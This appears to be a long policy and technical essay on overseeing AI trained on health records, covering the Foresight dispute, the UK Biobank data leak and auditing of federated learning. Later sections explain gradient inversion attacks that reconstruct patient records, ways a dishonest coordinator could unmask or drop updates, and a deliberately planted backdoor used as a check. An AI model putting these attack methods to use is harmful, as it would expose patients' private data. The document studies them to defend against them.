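*Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026), a companion paper from the same group, also warns against relying on averages, because an attack that does no better than guessing overall can still identify a few patients with rare histories. It calls for the developer or the data custodian to run such audits on individual patients. A TRE operator could do this by adding the canaries to the extract before handing it to the researchers. The researchers would then train the real model on data containing the canaries, and the operator could test that model before it leaves the TRE, without relying on anyone else's account.

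### The Foresight case

Foresight is the largest known attempt to train such a model inside a British TRE. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built it in NHS England's secure data environment from the de-identified records of 57 million people. The team's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), give eight datasets and about 8 billion medical events, while an earlier poster, *Foresight-SDE*, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events. These figures may well come from different versions of the data, but an outsider would need a manifest to know which version each model was trained on.

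The dispute concerned records from GPs, the family doctors who hold most of a patient's history in England. Each practice is legally the data controller for its own patients' records, as Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*. During the pandemic, NHS England collected these records in coded form for almost the whole population, to be used only for covid purposes. The British Heart Foundation (BHF) Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), brought together a consortium of universities that got access to the records for research on covid and heart disease. Foresight began in 2023 as one of many projects under the consortium's agreement.

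In May 2025 the project's backers announced it to the press. The British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* reported the researchers' view that it could transform care by showing where to intervene early. The joint IT committee of the BMA (the GPs' trade union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (their professional body) objected that it had not known anyone was using the covid data to train an AI model, and asked NHS England to stop the processing and refer itself to the ICO, the data protection regulator. By 4 June NHS England had paused the project while its data protection officer carried out a review, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025).

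NHS England defended the controls, saying that approved researchers had done the work inside the secure environment and that nothing could leave until NHS staff had checked that it did not identify anyone. It added that the GP Profession Advisory Group, which represents doctors, had reviewed the data-sharing agreement.

The campaign group medConfidential disputes that this amounted to approval. In a complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), it pointed out that the doctors' group had discussed the consortium's application in June 2020 and July 2021, well before Foresight existed. It found no mention of the model in the minutes of that group or of the Advisory Group for Data, which gives NHS England independent advice on access requests. A board run by HDR UK had been approving individual projects. The public register had an entry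 for the consortium, with 49 linked datasets, but medConfidential found nothing in it about Foresight.

Both accounts can be true, because the doctors' group could have reviewed the agreement without hearing about the model. NHS England's actions lend the complaint some support. According to medConfidential's reading of the minutes, in June 2025 NHS England closed the separate approval route and sent the consortium's other pending projects to the Advisory Group for Data, which at first did not support most of them.

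Whether Foresight counted as covid research also affects whose records belonged in the training set. Patients in England can opt out of having their data used for research, but NHS England did not apply these opt-outs to the covid collection because the emergency rules allowed an exception. If the project went beyond covid, the justification for including patients who had opted out is doubtful. The team said in its slides that the data was available only for covid-related research, and that the model and its predictions would stay in the environment under the same agreement. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* replies that the original publicity barely mentioned covid and promised predictions of heart attacks and hospital admissions in general. It adds that a legal direction issued in 2026 authorised wider reuse of the GP data. An overseer would still have to judge the training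 by the rules in force when it took place.

The ICO's investigation report does not appear to be public, nor does any other official document on whether the rules permitted the training of Foresight. The only detailed account of the report comes from medConfidential, which had complained. By that account, the ICO accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a covid project, and found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, so the complaint against HDR UK did not proceed. *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in the ICO's disclosure log, records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when somebody requested it. The Advisory Group for Data's *AGD minutes* (2025) for August record that NHS England's advisers also heard about the case in a confidential session.

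The research team published a preprint in August 2026. In the passage that medConfidential quotes, the team explains that before the pause it had trained several versions of the model, including on the full dataset, and run first evaluations of predictions about covid, but had not yet asked to take even the summary results out of the environment. medConfidential therefore questions what the earlier publicity was based on, since nobody outside the environment could have seen a checked result. Much of the publicity was about what the model might do one day, which needs no results. NHS England's claim, in a case study medConfidential also quotes, that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits" is harder to defend. Over a year after the pause, the project had still not resumed.

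Because Foresight had never left the trusted research environment, NHS England could stop all use of it by closing the researchers' access. If the team had trained it on downloaded records, a pause would have depended on the goodwill of everyone who had a copy. Outsiders could also check the publicity about the model against the fact that nobody had requested its release.

But the controls did not settle whether the project should have started. As far as anyone has reported, approved people used data they had permission to open, in the place where they were supposed to use it. If medConfidential is right, the fault lay in the approval, and nobody could have detected it from the access logs. The GP bodies objected after a press release, about two years after the work began. A register listing each model, its purpose and its datasets would have given them the chance to object before training.

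Even the list of datasets is in dispute. The preprint does not list a special covid dataset on ethnicity, although one aim of the project was to represent the whole population. According to medConfidential, every project in the consortium could access all of the consortium's data, so outsiders can't tell whether the team used the ethnicity dataset. NHS England could look into this, but what it could find out would depend on how detailed its logs are.

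### Keeping models inside

In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential proposes that large models built in a trusted research environment should never leave it. Researchers would also test the models there and take out only what they had learned about medicine. Its example is the RECOVERY trial, which found that the steroid dexamethasone helped certain groups of covid patients. Other scientists can check a finding like that, and doctors can act on it, without access to anyone's records, whereas a model file of several gigabytes might contain patient data that nobody can find.

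Keeping a model like Foresight inside the trusted research environment seems the right default. No existing test can certify that a very large model has not memorised anyone's data, the strongest attacks cost too much to run on it, and a release can't be undone. Keeping the model inside also lets the custodian retrain or delete it if patients withdraw or a court rules against the project.

The proposal is less convincing for the sepsis model. The model is useful because it can warn a nurse tonight about a particular patient, and no published finding can replace that if the warning depends on a complicated combination of 40 measurements. Jefferson and colleagues note that a hospital can put a model into use only if the model leaves the TRE. medConfidential argues that testing a model in the TRE is as feasible as building it there, but this is true only for patients whose records are already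 inside. Testing whether the model works in another country requires moving either the model or the data. For researchers who don't understand their own model, medConfidential suggests principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a set of numbers. That might help, but it won't generally turn a neural network into a rule that a doctor can follow.

The operator could also keep the model inside the TRE and let hospitals send it queries. It could then log every query and cut off anyone who seemed to be seeking information about individuals. But outsiders could still attempt membership inference through queries, and the TRE would have to run a clinical service day and night, which is very different from hosting research. Release is probably the better option for a small model with cautious settings that has withstood SACRO-ML's worst-case attacks.

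EU law will soon force a similar choice. The regulation that created the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health records across the EU, allows researchers to train and test algorithms on those records, but only in a secure processing environment, the EU's term for a TRE. The operator must admit only the people named in the permit and show them only the data it covers. It must also keep logs that identify each user for as long as an audit needs them, and keep access logs for at least a year. Users may download only non-personal data. Most of these rules apply from 26 March 2029, and the European Commission is due to set the detailed technical requirements by March 2027. A team that wants to take a trained model out will presumably have to show that no patient's data can be recovered from it.

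## How UK Biobank traced records that left its research platform

The EU's rule on downloads will work only if the secure environment stops records from leaving. UK Biobank's platform failed to stop this, and in April 2026 the charity had to work out whose copy of its data someone was offering for sale.

UK Biobank holds health data on 500,000 British volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their lives, gave biological samples and agreed to let the study follow them through their health records. Approved researchers anywhere in the world can use the data for health research in the public interest. From 2012 the charity let them download it under a contract that required them to keep it secure, not share it, and delete it when their project ended. In 2021 it opened a cloud service, the Research Analysis Platform, and from mid-2024 nearly all new work had to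 take place there.

On 14 April an anonymous researcher emailed to say that somebody was selling volunteers' data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. In June, UK Biobank (2026) published its Oversight Committee's account of what followed. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download from scientific websites, but three appeared to offer individual volunteers' records. Alibaba removed the listings with support from the British and Chinese governments. On 23 April, the day a minister told the House of Commons about the incident, the charity closed the platform to all researchers.

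UK Biobank already paid a company to monitor the internet and the dark web for its data, but nothing it had in place detected any of these listings. The committee's independent risk expert concluded that without the email, the charity might never have known about them.

### Matching a screenshot to a project

UK Biobank removes names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers before it releases any data. It gives each volunteer a permanent internal number, which it never shares. Researchers see a second number, which is specific to a single approved application, according to a tender document on Contracts Finder, the UK government's procurement site. The same volunteer therefore has a different number in each project, which makes it harder for two teams to combine their datasets and lets UK Biobank identify which project a copy came from.

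The committee explains only that analysts compared the data on offer with the charity's internal systems, but project-specific numbers would make a screenshot enough. Suppose each project gives its 500,000 volunteers random numbers from the 9 million that have seven digits. Any one number then has a 1 in 18 chance of also being in use in some other given project. UK Biobank has sent downloads to more than 4,000 projects, so a single row would match over 200 of them by luck. The chance that five rows all match a given wrong project is

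$$\left(\tfrac{1}{18}\right)^5 \approx \tfrac{1}{1{,}900{,}000},$$

and the chance that they match any of 4,000 wrong projects is about 0.2%. The real numbering may work differently, but a handful of rows should still be plenty.

However, a project can include researchers from several institutions, and the numbers don't distinguish between them. They presumably don't show how the data got out either, because a table that a team downloaded with permission in 2022 would have the same numbers as one it took off the platform without permission in 2026. A seller can also delete the numbers or replace them with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Analysts could probably still recognise the data as UK Biobank's from the measurements, but if many projects had received the same measurements, they couldn't tell which project's copy it was.

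### The four instances

The first listing, the one in the email, offered tables covering all 500,000 volunteers, including their coded diagnoses. Staff posed as a buyer, and the seller sent screenshots that matched a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital in China. The researcher in charge replied that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had logged in with a colleague's credentials, exported the data and put it up for sale.

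The second listing offered computer code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of a table. The numbers in the screenshot came from a project that Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital ran with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher in Beijing contacted the seller, looked at the dataset and said it was not the one their project had received. UK Biobank asked for a copy and confirmed this. It had released that dataset to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital and several collaborators. Nobody has explained how the Beijing project's numbers got into the screenshot. The seller may have had data from both projects, or may have copied the picture from someone else. UK Biobank banned the two hospitals running the Beijing project while it investigated, and wrote to the Shanghai group.

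The third listing was too vague to trace from its text, so the charity's monitoring company obtained an extract of the data. The extract matched a project at Tongji Hospital, whose lead researcher said a temporary employee had accessed the platform through a registered colleague's account. The hospital reported that it had inspected every storage device the employee used and found no other UK Biobank data.

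After the story became public, a second anonymous researcher accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that sells training in medical data analysis, of using volunteers' records without permission. The researcher supplied a sample, but analysts could not conclusively link it to any project. The committee does not say why, though missing or altered numbers would explain it. However, a screenshot in MUMDATA's public teaching material matched a project at Soochow University, and UK Biobank demanded an explanation from the university.

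The tracing method therefore worked well at finding projects. In the second instance, the charity would have blamed the wrong project for the dataset if it had relied on the screenshot alone.

### How records could leave as results

In August 2024 the platform's supplier finished blocking downloads of all the data files that UK Biobank provided. Researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they needed to take their results away to publish them. The block applied only to the original files, so someone could open the table of diagnoses, drop a few columns, save the rest under a new name and download it as if it were a research result. The charity prohibited this in its rules and told researchers so in compulsory training, but nothing on the platform prevented it.

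An output check would probably have stopped a table with a row for every volunteer. UK Biobank said it followed the Five Safes, but for "safe outputs" it reviewed researchers' publications, which come out long after the files have left the platform. The supplier's alerts about unusual downloads also came after the downloads had happened.

UK Biobank knew that its platform had no output checks. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government not to add GP records until checks were in place. It had estimated that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff, and was buying an automated system. Meanwhile, hospital diagnoses stayed available on the platform, although the same reasoning applied to them. In March 2026, a month before the email, the campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the charity claimed to run a trusted research environment,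 "seemingly without output checking", and that nobody independent had assessed it.

### What the logs and the hospitals can establish

To trace records from a project to an individual, UK Biobank needs either logs or an admission from the person responsible. The platform's supplier provided archived logs going back to mid-2024, but the charity had only started to review them when the committee reported, and the committee warned that they might be incomplete. In the two cases of borrowed credentials, even a complete log would identify the colleague who held the account, not the person who used it. It could still show whether and when a large file left the platform through that account.

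The committee's account of how the data got out depends heavily on what the hospitals told it. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases people modified the records on the platform and then exported them. But the Second Xiangya project had also downloaded data in earlier years, and there is no account of who took the data in the second listing. The committee acknowledges that it had little chance to verify the institutions' statements, and that it does not know the sellers' motives or who stood to gain. The hospitals may have told the truth, but a hospital facing a ban has reason to blame a leak on one junior person and to say that this person kept none of the data.

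The committee was not fully independent either. Most of its members already sat on other UK Biobank committees, and its secretary, the charity's general counsel, was one of the executives it interviewed. The ICO has opened a separate inquiry into whether a third party committed a criminal offence, which may test the account more rigorously.

UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before the 2024 change. Around 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted it, and in April 2026 some 1,200 unfinished projects still held copies. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that the incident illustrates the weakness of relying on checks before access, and that audit logs need to be tied to institutions' responsibility for what happens to the data later. UK Biobank's contracts included this responsibility and a right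 to audit deletion, but it had not enforced them firmly enough to know where its data was.

Some researchers accidentally made their copies public by uploading volunteers' data to code-sharing sites, mostly GitHub, along with the analysis code that scientific journals often require them to publish. The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* reports that an investigation in March 2026 found dozens of such cases. Its headline is wrong about the later sale listings, which offered tables of health data. UK Biobank has never allowed whole genomes to leave the platform. The project numbers can show which team's data is on a public page, but not who copied it before the page came down.

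### Models trained on the missing copies

This tracing method does not work on a trained model. The volunteer's project number only labels a row, so anyone training a model to predict disease would normally leave it out, and the model's parameters would contain no number to look up.

UK Biobank publishes a summary of every approved project and could ask each team which models it has built. Nobody can list the models built by people who obtained a table from a seller or copied one from GitHub. A researcher can truthfully confirm deleting a table and still keep a model trained on it. Before the platform closed, researchers could presumably also have taken trained models away as results, without the tests that an output check might apply.

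If a suspicious model turned up, UK Biobank could try membership inference with its whole dataset. But the first listing offered data on all 500,000 volunteers, so if the model had been trained on all of that data, no volunteers would be left to serve as a comparison group. Even a clear result would show only that the model had learned from UK Biobank's data, not whether its builder belonged to one of the thousands of teams that have had permission to use it.

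The committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on volunteers' records to reproduce them, and wants a faster review of the danger. That may be too pessimistic for a carefully trained model, since Stibbe and colleagues' model of hospital records had memorised little. But the worry is fair for untested models, which will almost certainly include any model trained on a leaked table.

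### How serious was the leak?

UK Biobank believes that it contained the incident quickly and that nobody bought data through the listings. It knows of no case in 14 years in which anyone identified a volunteer without that person's help. Its chief executive, Collins (2026), had given volunteers much the same assurance in March after the reports about GitHub. The charity withholds rare occupations and free-text medical notes, and normally gives locations only on request and to the nearest square kilometre or a similar area. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 volunteers whom the charity could contact had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw.

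In a June document, medConfidential says the detailed NHS data, the questionnaires and the summaries of genetic and protein data have "all leaked." It estimates that a volunteer's data now costs about as much as a pint of beer.

Neither side has proved its case. The charity's confidence about sales is hard to justify from the marketplace alone, because Xianyu only advertises goods and sellers deliver files by other means, such as cloud storage. The monitoring company obtained real records, so somebody else could have done the same. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that no volunteer has been identified, because someone who worked out a volunteer's identity privately would have no reason to report it. The low number of withdrawals reflects volunteers' trust and does not show how great the danger is. The committee found a lack of hard evidence on the risk and called for a proper statistical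 study that takes the latest AI models into account.

The traced samples do not establish that everything has leaked. In the first instance, staff saw screenshots with a limited set of fields, not a table of 500,000 people. Four of the five datasets that the monitoring company obtained contained only public statistics. But hundreds of institutions have yet to confirm deletion, so UK Biobank can't show that medConfidential is wrong, and it is safer to assume that more copies are circulating than UK Biobank has found.

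### The remedies and the delayed reopening

The committee made nine recommendations, and the charity's board accepted them all:

1. Tell a standing committee of the board about an incident within 24 hours.
2. Be able to contact every volunteer on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of the charity's own security.
4. Review how researchers get access, how the charity monitors them and how it punishes misuse.
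5. Set up a security team that actively looks for misuse and exposed data.
6. Get researchers to delete downloaded data, and audit a selection of them according to risk.
7. Stop individual records from leaving the platform.
8. Commission research into the risk of identifying volunteers.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board is willing to accept.

Deleting old copies and blocking new ones should do most to prevent another sale. None of the nine would create a register of models trained on the data, although the charity could require one from approved projects at little cost.

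An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the recommendations were strong enough and that the most important change was keeping volunteers' records on the platform. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* argues that good practice already exists but that the system as a whole lacks the oversight to make sure people follow it. UK Biobank's experience supports this, since it could adopt the Five Safes and still interpret "safe outputs" in its own way.

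When the government announced the incident to the Commons, it promised guidance on controlling research data (Hansard, 2026). In July it published the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which sets out how holders of this data should make it available to approved users. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) summarises the main expectations, which are that major holders should use secure data environments, control access from abroad and base their security on the Five Safes.

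UK Biobank plans to reopen in stages. Collins (2026) writes in *UKB-RAP* that researchers will at first be able to work on the platform but download nothing. Staff will then check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system will follow. Collins aims to have the system by early 2027, while the detailed schedule in the committee's report puts completion between April and June. An airlock will hold each file a researcher wants to remove, and AI software will classify it as safe or needing human review.

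The committee expects that once either kind of check is running, an incident like this "should no longer be possible". The checks would probably stop someone from exporting a plain table under a new name. A determined insider could still hide records in a file that looks like a result, but the charity would at least have a record of who asked to export it.

The reopening also gives UK Biobank a way to enforce its old contracts. Researchers will regain access only if their institution has confirmed deletion for every finished project, so colleagues who need the platform have a reason to chase missing confirmations. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, outside experts must also confirm that the platform is secure, and the public bodies that supply health records must agree to share them again. UK Biobank is also adding controls on uploads from untrusted sources.

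UK Biobank had hoped to start reopening the platform in September, but researchers were still asking for a date in the middle of that month. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had cleared the platform and that the charity was waiting for approval from the government and the health-data bodies, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). By early December there was no public confirmation that researchers were back at work. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) announces a users' meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening", nearly eight months after the platform closed.

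## Auditing federated learning without seeing the records

UK Biobank's troubles began with copies of its data that it had given out. Federated learning requires no such copies because the data never leaves its holder. A hospital can still read its own records and show them to an auditor, but an overseer has no single place from which to inspect everything. How much an overseer can learn from the centre depends on what the coordinator sees.

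### What updates reveal

In the basic version of the three-hospital sepsis project, the coordinator receives three updates per round, each with the hospital's name and record count. If the coordinator keeps these, an overseer can later redo the averaging, check that the result matches the shared model, and see how each hospital changed the parameters.

But the coordinator may also be able to work out some of the patient records from the updates. Suppose the first layer of the sepsis model takes in a patient's age, temperature and blood lactate, and that one of its units responds to only one patient in the hospital's training batch. The unit has a weight for each input and a constant called the bias. A training step changes the bias by some amount and each weight by that amount times the patient's value for that input. If the bias changes by 0.02 and the weights by 1.4, 0.78 and 0.08, dividing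 the weight changes by 0.02 gives the patient's age (70), temperature (39°C) and lactate level (4).

In a large batch, most units respond to several patients at once, which mixes their values together. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, found a way to separate many of them. After recovering one record, they subtract its contribution from every other unit it affected. This often leaves another unit with only one record, which they can then recover. Just by observing honest training, they recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128, and every row in a batch of 64 rows of tabular data. When the coordinator also tampered with the model, they recovered over 90% of the records in batches of several hundred on many datasets.

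The attack works on updates from a single training step, and only on models whose first layer has a particular, fairly common design. In Düsing and Cimiano's study, the intensive care units made three passes over their data before each update, so each update combined many training steps.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring. The researchers studied attacks that guess an image, calculate the update it would have produced, and adjust the guess until that update matches the real one. They concluded that such attacks are unlikely to work on modern image models if the coordinator follows the rules, even when the update comes from a single image. Several of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company, so they have an interest in the answer. Their result is compatible with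 the other one because they excluded attacks that calculate the records directly. They tested only images and leave open whether their conclusions apply to other data, such as the tables of measurements used in a sepsis model.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the parameters each provider shared might contain sensitive information that the other could reconstruct, and the pilot did not continue. The Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to the technique, provided that projects assess the risks properly. In Britain, the ICO advises anyone using federated learning to combine it with other protections, such as secure aggregation.

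### How secure aggregation works

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates without learning any individual update. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a version at Google for training on phones. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

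Suppose that hospitals A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1 for some parameter. A and B agree on the mask 10, A and C on −3, and B and C on 5. The first hospital in each pair adds the mask and the second subtracts it.

| Hospital | True update | Masks | Coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +10 − 3 | 11 |
| B | 7 | −10 + 5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | +3 − 5 | −1 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the coordinator gets the correct total of 12. In the real protocol, the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so every masked value is equally likely and the coordinator can learn nothing from one alone. For a weighted average, each hospital multiplies its update by its number of records before masking it. The coordinator learns only the total number of records, so a hospital that overstates its count is even harder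 to catch than before.

The method must handle participants that drop out. If C's connection fails after the hospitals have agreed on the masks, the coordinator holds 11 and 2, which add up to 13 instead of the correct 11. To prevent this, each hospital splits the secret behind its masks into pieces and gives them to the others in advance. If enough of the others respond, the coordinator can reconstruct the missing hospital's masks and remove them from the total.

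A dishonest coordinator could abuse this by receiving C's −1 and then claiming that C had dropped out. With C's masks, it could then work out the true update of 1. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have every hospital add a second mask of its own. The other hospitals will help remove the shared masks of a hospital that has dropped out or the second mask of one that is still present, but never both for the same hospital.

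Secure aggregation also protects small groups less well. If A and B share their updates, 4 and 7, with each other, they can subtract both from the total to learn C's. This is much less of a concern for Google's phones, which train in groups of thousands.

### The cost to the overseer

Suppose that C's update is 100 instead of 1, through error or malice. The coordinator receives the masked value, 98, and calculates a total of 111. It may notice that the total is strange, but it can't tell which hospital was responsible. Without the masks, it would see that C's update was far larger than the others, but it could also try to reconstruct C's patient records from that update.

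*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes a key tension in the field, which is that stronger privacy often leaves the coordinator less to check. This affects robust aggregation methods, which limit the influence of unusual updates and normally need to compare participants' updates to do so. It also affects later investigations. If a model's mistake harms a patient, an overseer can't use the coordinator's files to find out which hospital's updates led to it, because those files contain only masked numbers and totals.

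The overseer then needs evidence other than the updates. They could inspect the records at each hospital, require proof that each party did its calculation correctly, or have the training run on hardware that can show which program it ran.

### Inspecting each hospital

An auditor inside a hospital can check that hospital's share of the data as fully as an auditor of a central data lake could. They can compare the training file with patients' charts and check who opted out. They can also rerun the hospital's part of the training, because the coordinator sends every participant the same model at the start of a round. The rerun requires the hospital to keep its random settings, its unmasked update and a hashed manifest of the data. Three hospitals would need three such audits, possibly under three sets of rules, and nobody could audit millions of phones this way.

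Auditors can compare findings across hospitals only if the hospitals keep their records in the same way. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) used 122,251 intensive care stays from three American health systems in Chicago and Boston. Experts had mapped each system's codes for laboratory tests and vital signs to a shared format called CLIF. The team then turned every patient's history into a sequence of codes from a single list of 1,344. An auditor could therefore ask each site how many of its training patients had needed a ventilator and trust that the answers meant the same thing.

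Two university ethics boards approved the study, and a data-use agreement covered the third dataset. A shared format doesn't record which patients' records a site used for training. The study also included a model trained on the pooled records for comparison, so it did not test how well an audit works when the records stay at separate sites.

Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026), in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, concentrate on permission. They built a platform called FLA³ for BloodCounts!, a consortium that studies routine blood tests, and installed it at five institutions in Britain, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. Each study on the platform has its own list of members and an expiry date. Before every round of training, the coordinator's server checks three things about each hospital:

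- The study's approval is still valid.
- The hospital belongs to this study and its membership has not expired.
- Its role allows it to train the model, not just to evaluate it.

If any answer is no, or information is missing, the server refuses the hospital's contribution. It records each decision in a log and can sign the entry so that later changes to it are detectable. An overseer would also want a copy of the log as it grows, because signatures on separate entries would not by themselves show that somebody had deleted one. The permission rules gave the expected answer in all 47 test cases, including attempts to get round them by leaving out information.

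FLA³ would catch a hospital that kept training after its ethics approval ran out, which Zhang and colleagues say could invalidate a whole study. It would have done little about the dispute over NHS England's Foresight model, which was about whether a broad approval covered the project. It also doesn't check the model updates hospitals send, so an approved hospital can still send a harmful one. The five institutions had installed the platform but were still waiting for approval to train a model together. In the meantime, Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulation using records from 25 English blood donation centres.

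Even so, this is more than most health projects do. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 89 federated learning methods for healthcare, which found that 87 had no way to confirm the identity of participating computers. Another review found that only about 5% of studies in the field involved real deployment. Existing networks, such as FeTS for brain tumour scans, rely mainly on agreements between institutions to enforce their rules. Neither BloodCounts! nor the American study reports an audit in which an outsider compared each hospital's records with the data it had trained on. Site audits are possible, but there is little evidence that health consortia carry them out.

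### Proving that a hospital trained as agreed

An auditor who cannot visit could ask for proof instead. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OPFL*, propose a system in which participants commit to their data and their updates before they know which ones will be audited. For the sepsis project it would work like this:

1. Before training, each hospital hashes every training record together with a secret random number, which stops anyone from guessing a record and checking the guess against the hash. It publishes a single Merkle root for the whole dataset and pays a deposit.
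2. In each round, the hospital trains on the data it has committed to and publishes a hash of its update. It splits the update into pieces and sends them to a committee of verifiers, none of whom can read it alone.
3. The committee checks that the pieces match the published hash. The system then picks some updates at random to audit.
4. For each of these, the hospital also sends the training data in pieces. The committee's computers jointly repeat the training step using secure multi-party computation, a method of calculating on the pieces without putting the data back together.
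5. If the result differs too much from the update, the system leaves that update out of the shared model and the hospital loses its deposit.

Some difference is normal, because the committee's method rounds numbers differently from an ordinary graphics chip. Su and colleagues measure the usual differences in advance and set the limits at three times the largest difference for one model and four times for another. When they used only 20 training steps to set the limits for one language model, the system rejected up to 32% of honest updates, but it rejected none when they used 100 steps.

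Repeating the calculation this way is slow, so the system audits only a sample of rounds. Suppose a hospital skips its training in 100 of 1,000 rounds and makes up the updates. If the system audits each round with probability $p$, the chance of catching at least one false update is $1-(1-p)^{100}$, the same formula as for replaying steps in a data lake. Su and colleagues estimated the costs for five participants training a very small image model for 1,000 rounds.

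| Share of updates audited | Chance of catching the hospital | Time for checking and combining | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 19 seconds | 1.76 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 96 seconds | 1.12 |
| 10% | Over 99.99% | 192 seconds | 1.11 |
| All | 100% | 32 minutes | None |

The deposit is a multiple of what the hospital would save by skipping the work. It has to be larger when audits are rarer, so that cheating is still unprofitable on average. This calculation works for a participant that wants to save on computing, but a saboteur might gain much more than those savings from a successful attack and accept losing the deposit.

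In tests on three models, the system caught every false update, including old updates sent again, reversed ones and exaggerated ones, and rejected no honest ones. Su and colleagues also designed attacks to get past the checks, and none succeeded. Simpler rules that only limit an update's size let through up to 99.5% of similar attacks on the smallest model. The tests audited every update, so they measure how well the check works but not how often a sampled audit would miss a false update. For the two language models, the larger of which has 600 million parameters, the tests covered only fine-tuning of the last two layers. The system also depends on most of the verifiers being honest.

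Su and colleagues state that OPFL does not stop a participant that trains honestly on poisoned data. In one of their tests, they swapped the labels on some data during training, and the system caught it because the result no longer matched the data that the participant had committed to. But a hospital that falsified the labels before committing to the data would pass, as it would with proofs of training in a data lake.

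A site audit could fill this gap. An auditor at the hospital could pick some of the committed records at random, ask for the secret numbers, recompute the hashes and compare the records with the patients' charts. OPFL would then connect the update to the committed data, and the auditor would connect that data to real patients without anyone else needing to see the records.

### Checking the coordinator

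The coordinator can also cheat by leaving out some clients' updates. Qin, Yang and Tang (2026) point out in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* that secure aggregation protects the updates from the coordinator but does not guarantee that it uses them all. Suppose the coordinator pretends that B has dropped out and publishes 5, the sum of A's 4 and C's 1. The hospitals receive a new model that looks normal, and B can't easily tell that its patients had no influence on it. Hospitals and banks often hire an outside company as coordinator, and that company may want to leave out updates to save on computing or to favour one client.

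Cryptographers have designed proofs that the coordinator added up the updates correctly, but these require more computation as the model grows. Qin and colleagues suggest a check that requires less. In each round, one secretly chosen participant trains its copy of the model to respond to a private signal, for example to label any picture with a small coloured square in the corner as a bird. The participant exaggerates this part of its update so that the effect remains after averaging. If the new shared model does not respond to the signal, the coordinator probably left the update out. Further training soon erases the response.

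In experiments on small images, this method had a 99.99% probability of detecting a coordinator that left out updates over 100 rounds. It is much less likely to detect a single omission. If three hospitals take turns checking, a coordinator that drops one of them in one round has at most a one in three chance of dropping the hospital that is checking.

The signal also seems a poor fit for a medical model because it is a backdoor, even if a harmless and temporary one. An overseer looking for real backdoors would have to distinguish them from the permitted ones, and a defence that limits exaggerated updates might remove the signal.

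Signed receipts look more suitable for hospitals. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which deals with recordings of brain activity, adds signed messages about which participants the coordinator has included, making it harder for the coordinator to lie about who dropped out. The design assumes that everyone behaves honestly during the initial key registration.

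### Google's attested system

Participants can agree on a program and have hardware confirm that nothing else accessed their data, instead of proving each calculation. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe such a system, which Google now uses to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. The system relies on attestation from trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer that even its operator is not supposed to be able to read.

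A training run goes through these stages:

1. A developer writes the training program and puts its full text into an access policy. The policy also lists hashes of the software that will run the program.
2. Google publishes the policy in a transparency log, a public record that anyone can inspect.
3. Each phone checks that the policy is in the log, along with the software of the service that manages the encryption keys. This service itself runs in protected hardware.
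4. The phone encrypts its training data, ties it to the policy and uploads it.
5. When a protected machine asks for the keys to the data, the key service checks its attestation. It releases the keys only if the machine is running software that the policy allows.
6. The program trains the model inside the protected area, with differential privacy to limit the influence of any one phone. Only the results come out in readable form.

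The keys also expire, after 30 days in one example, and from then on no program should be able to read the data.

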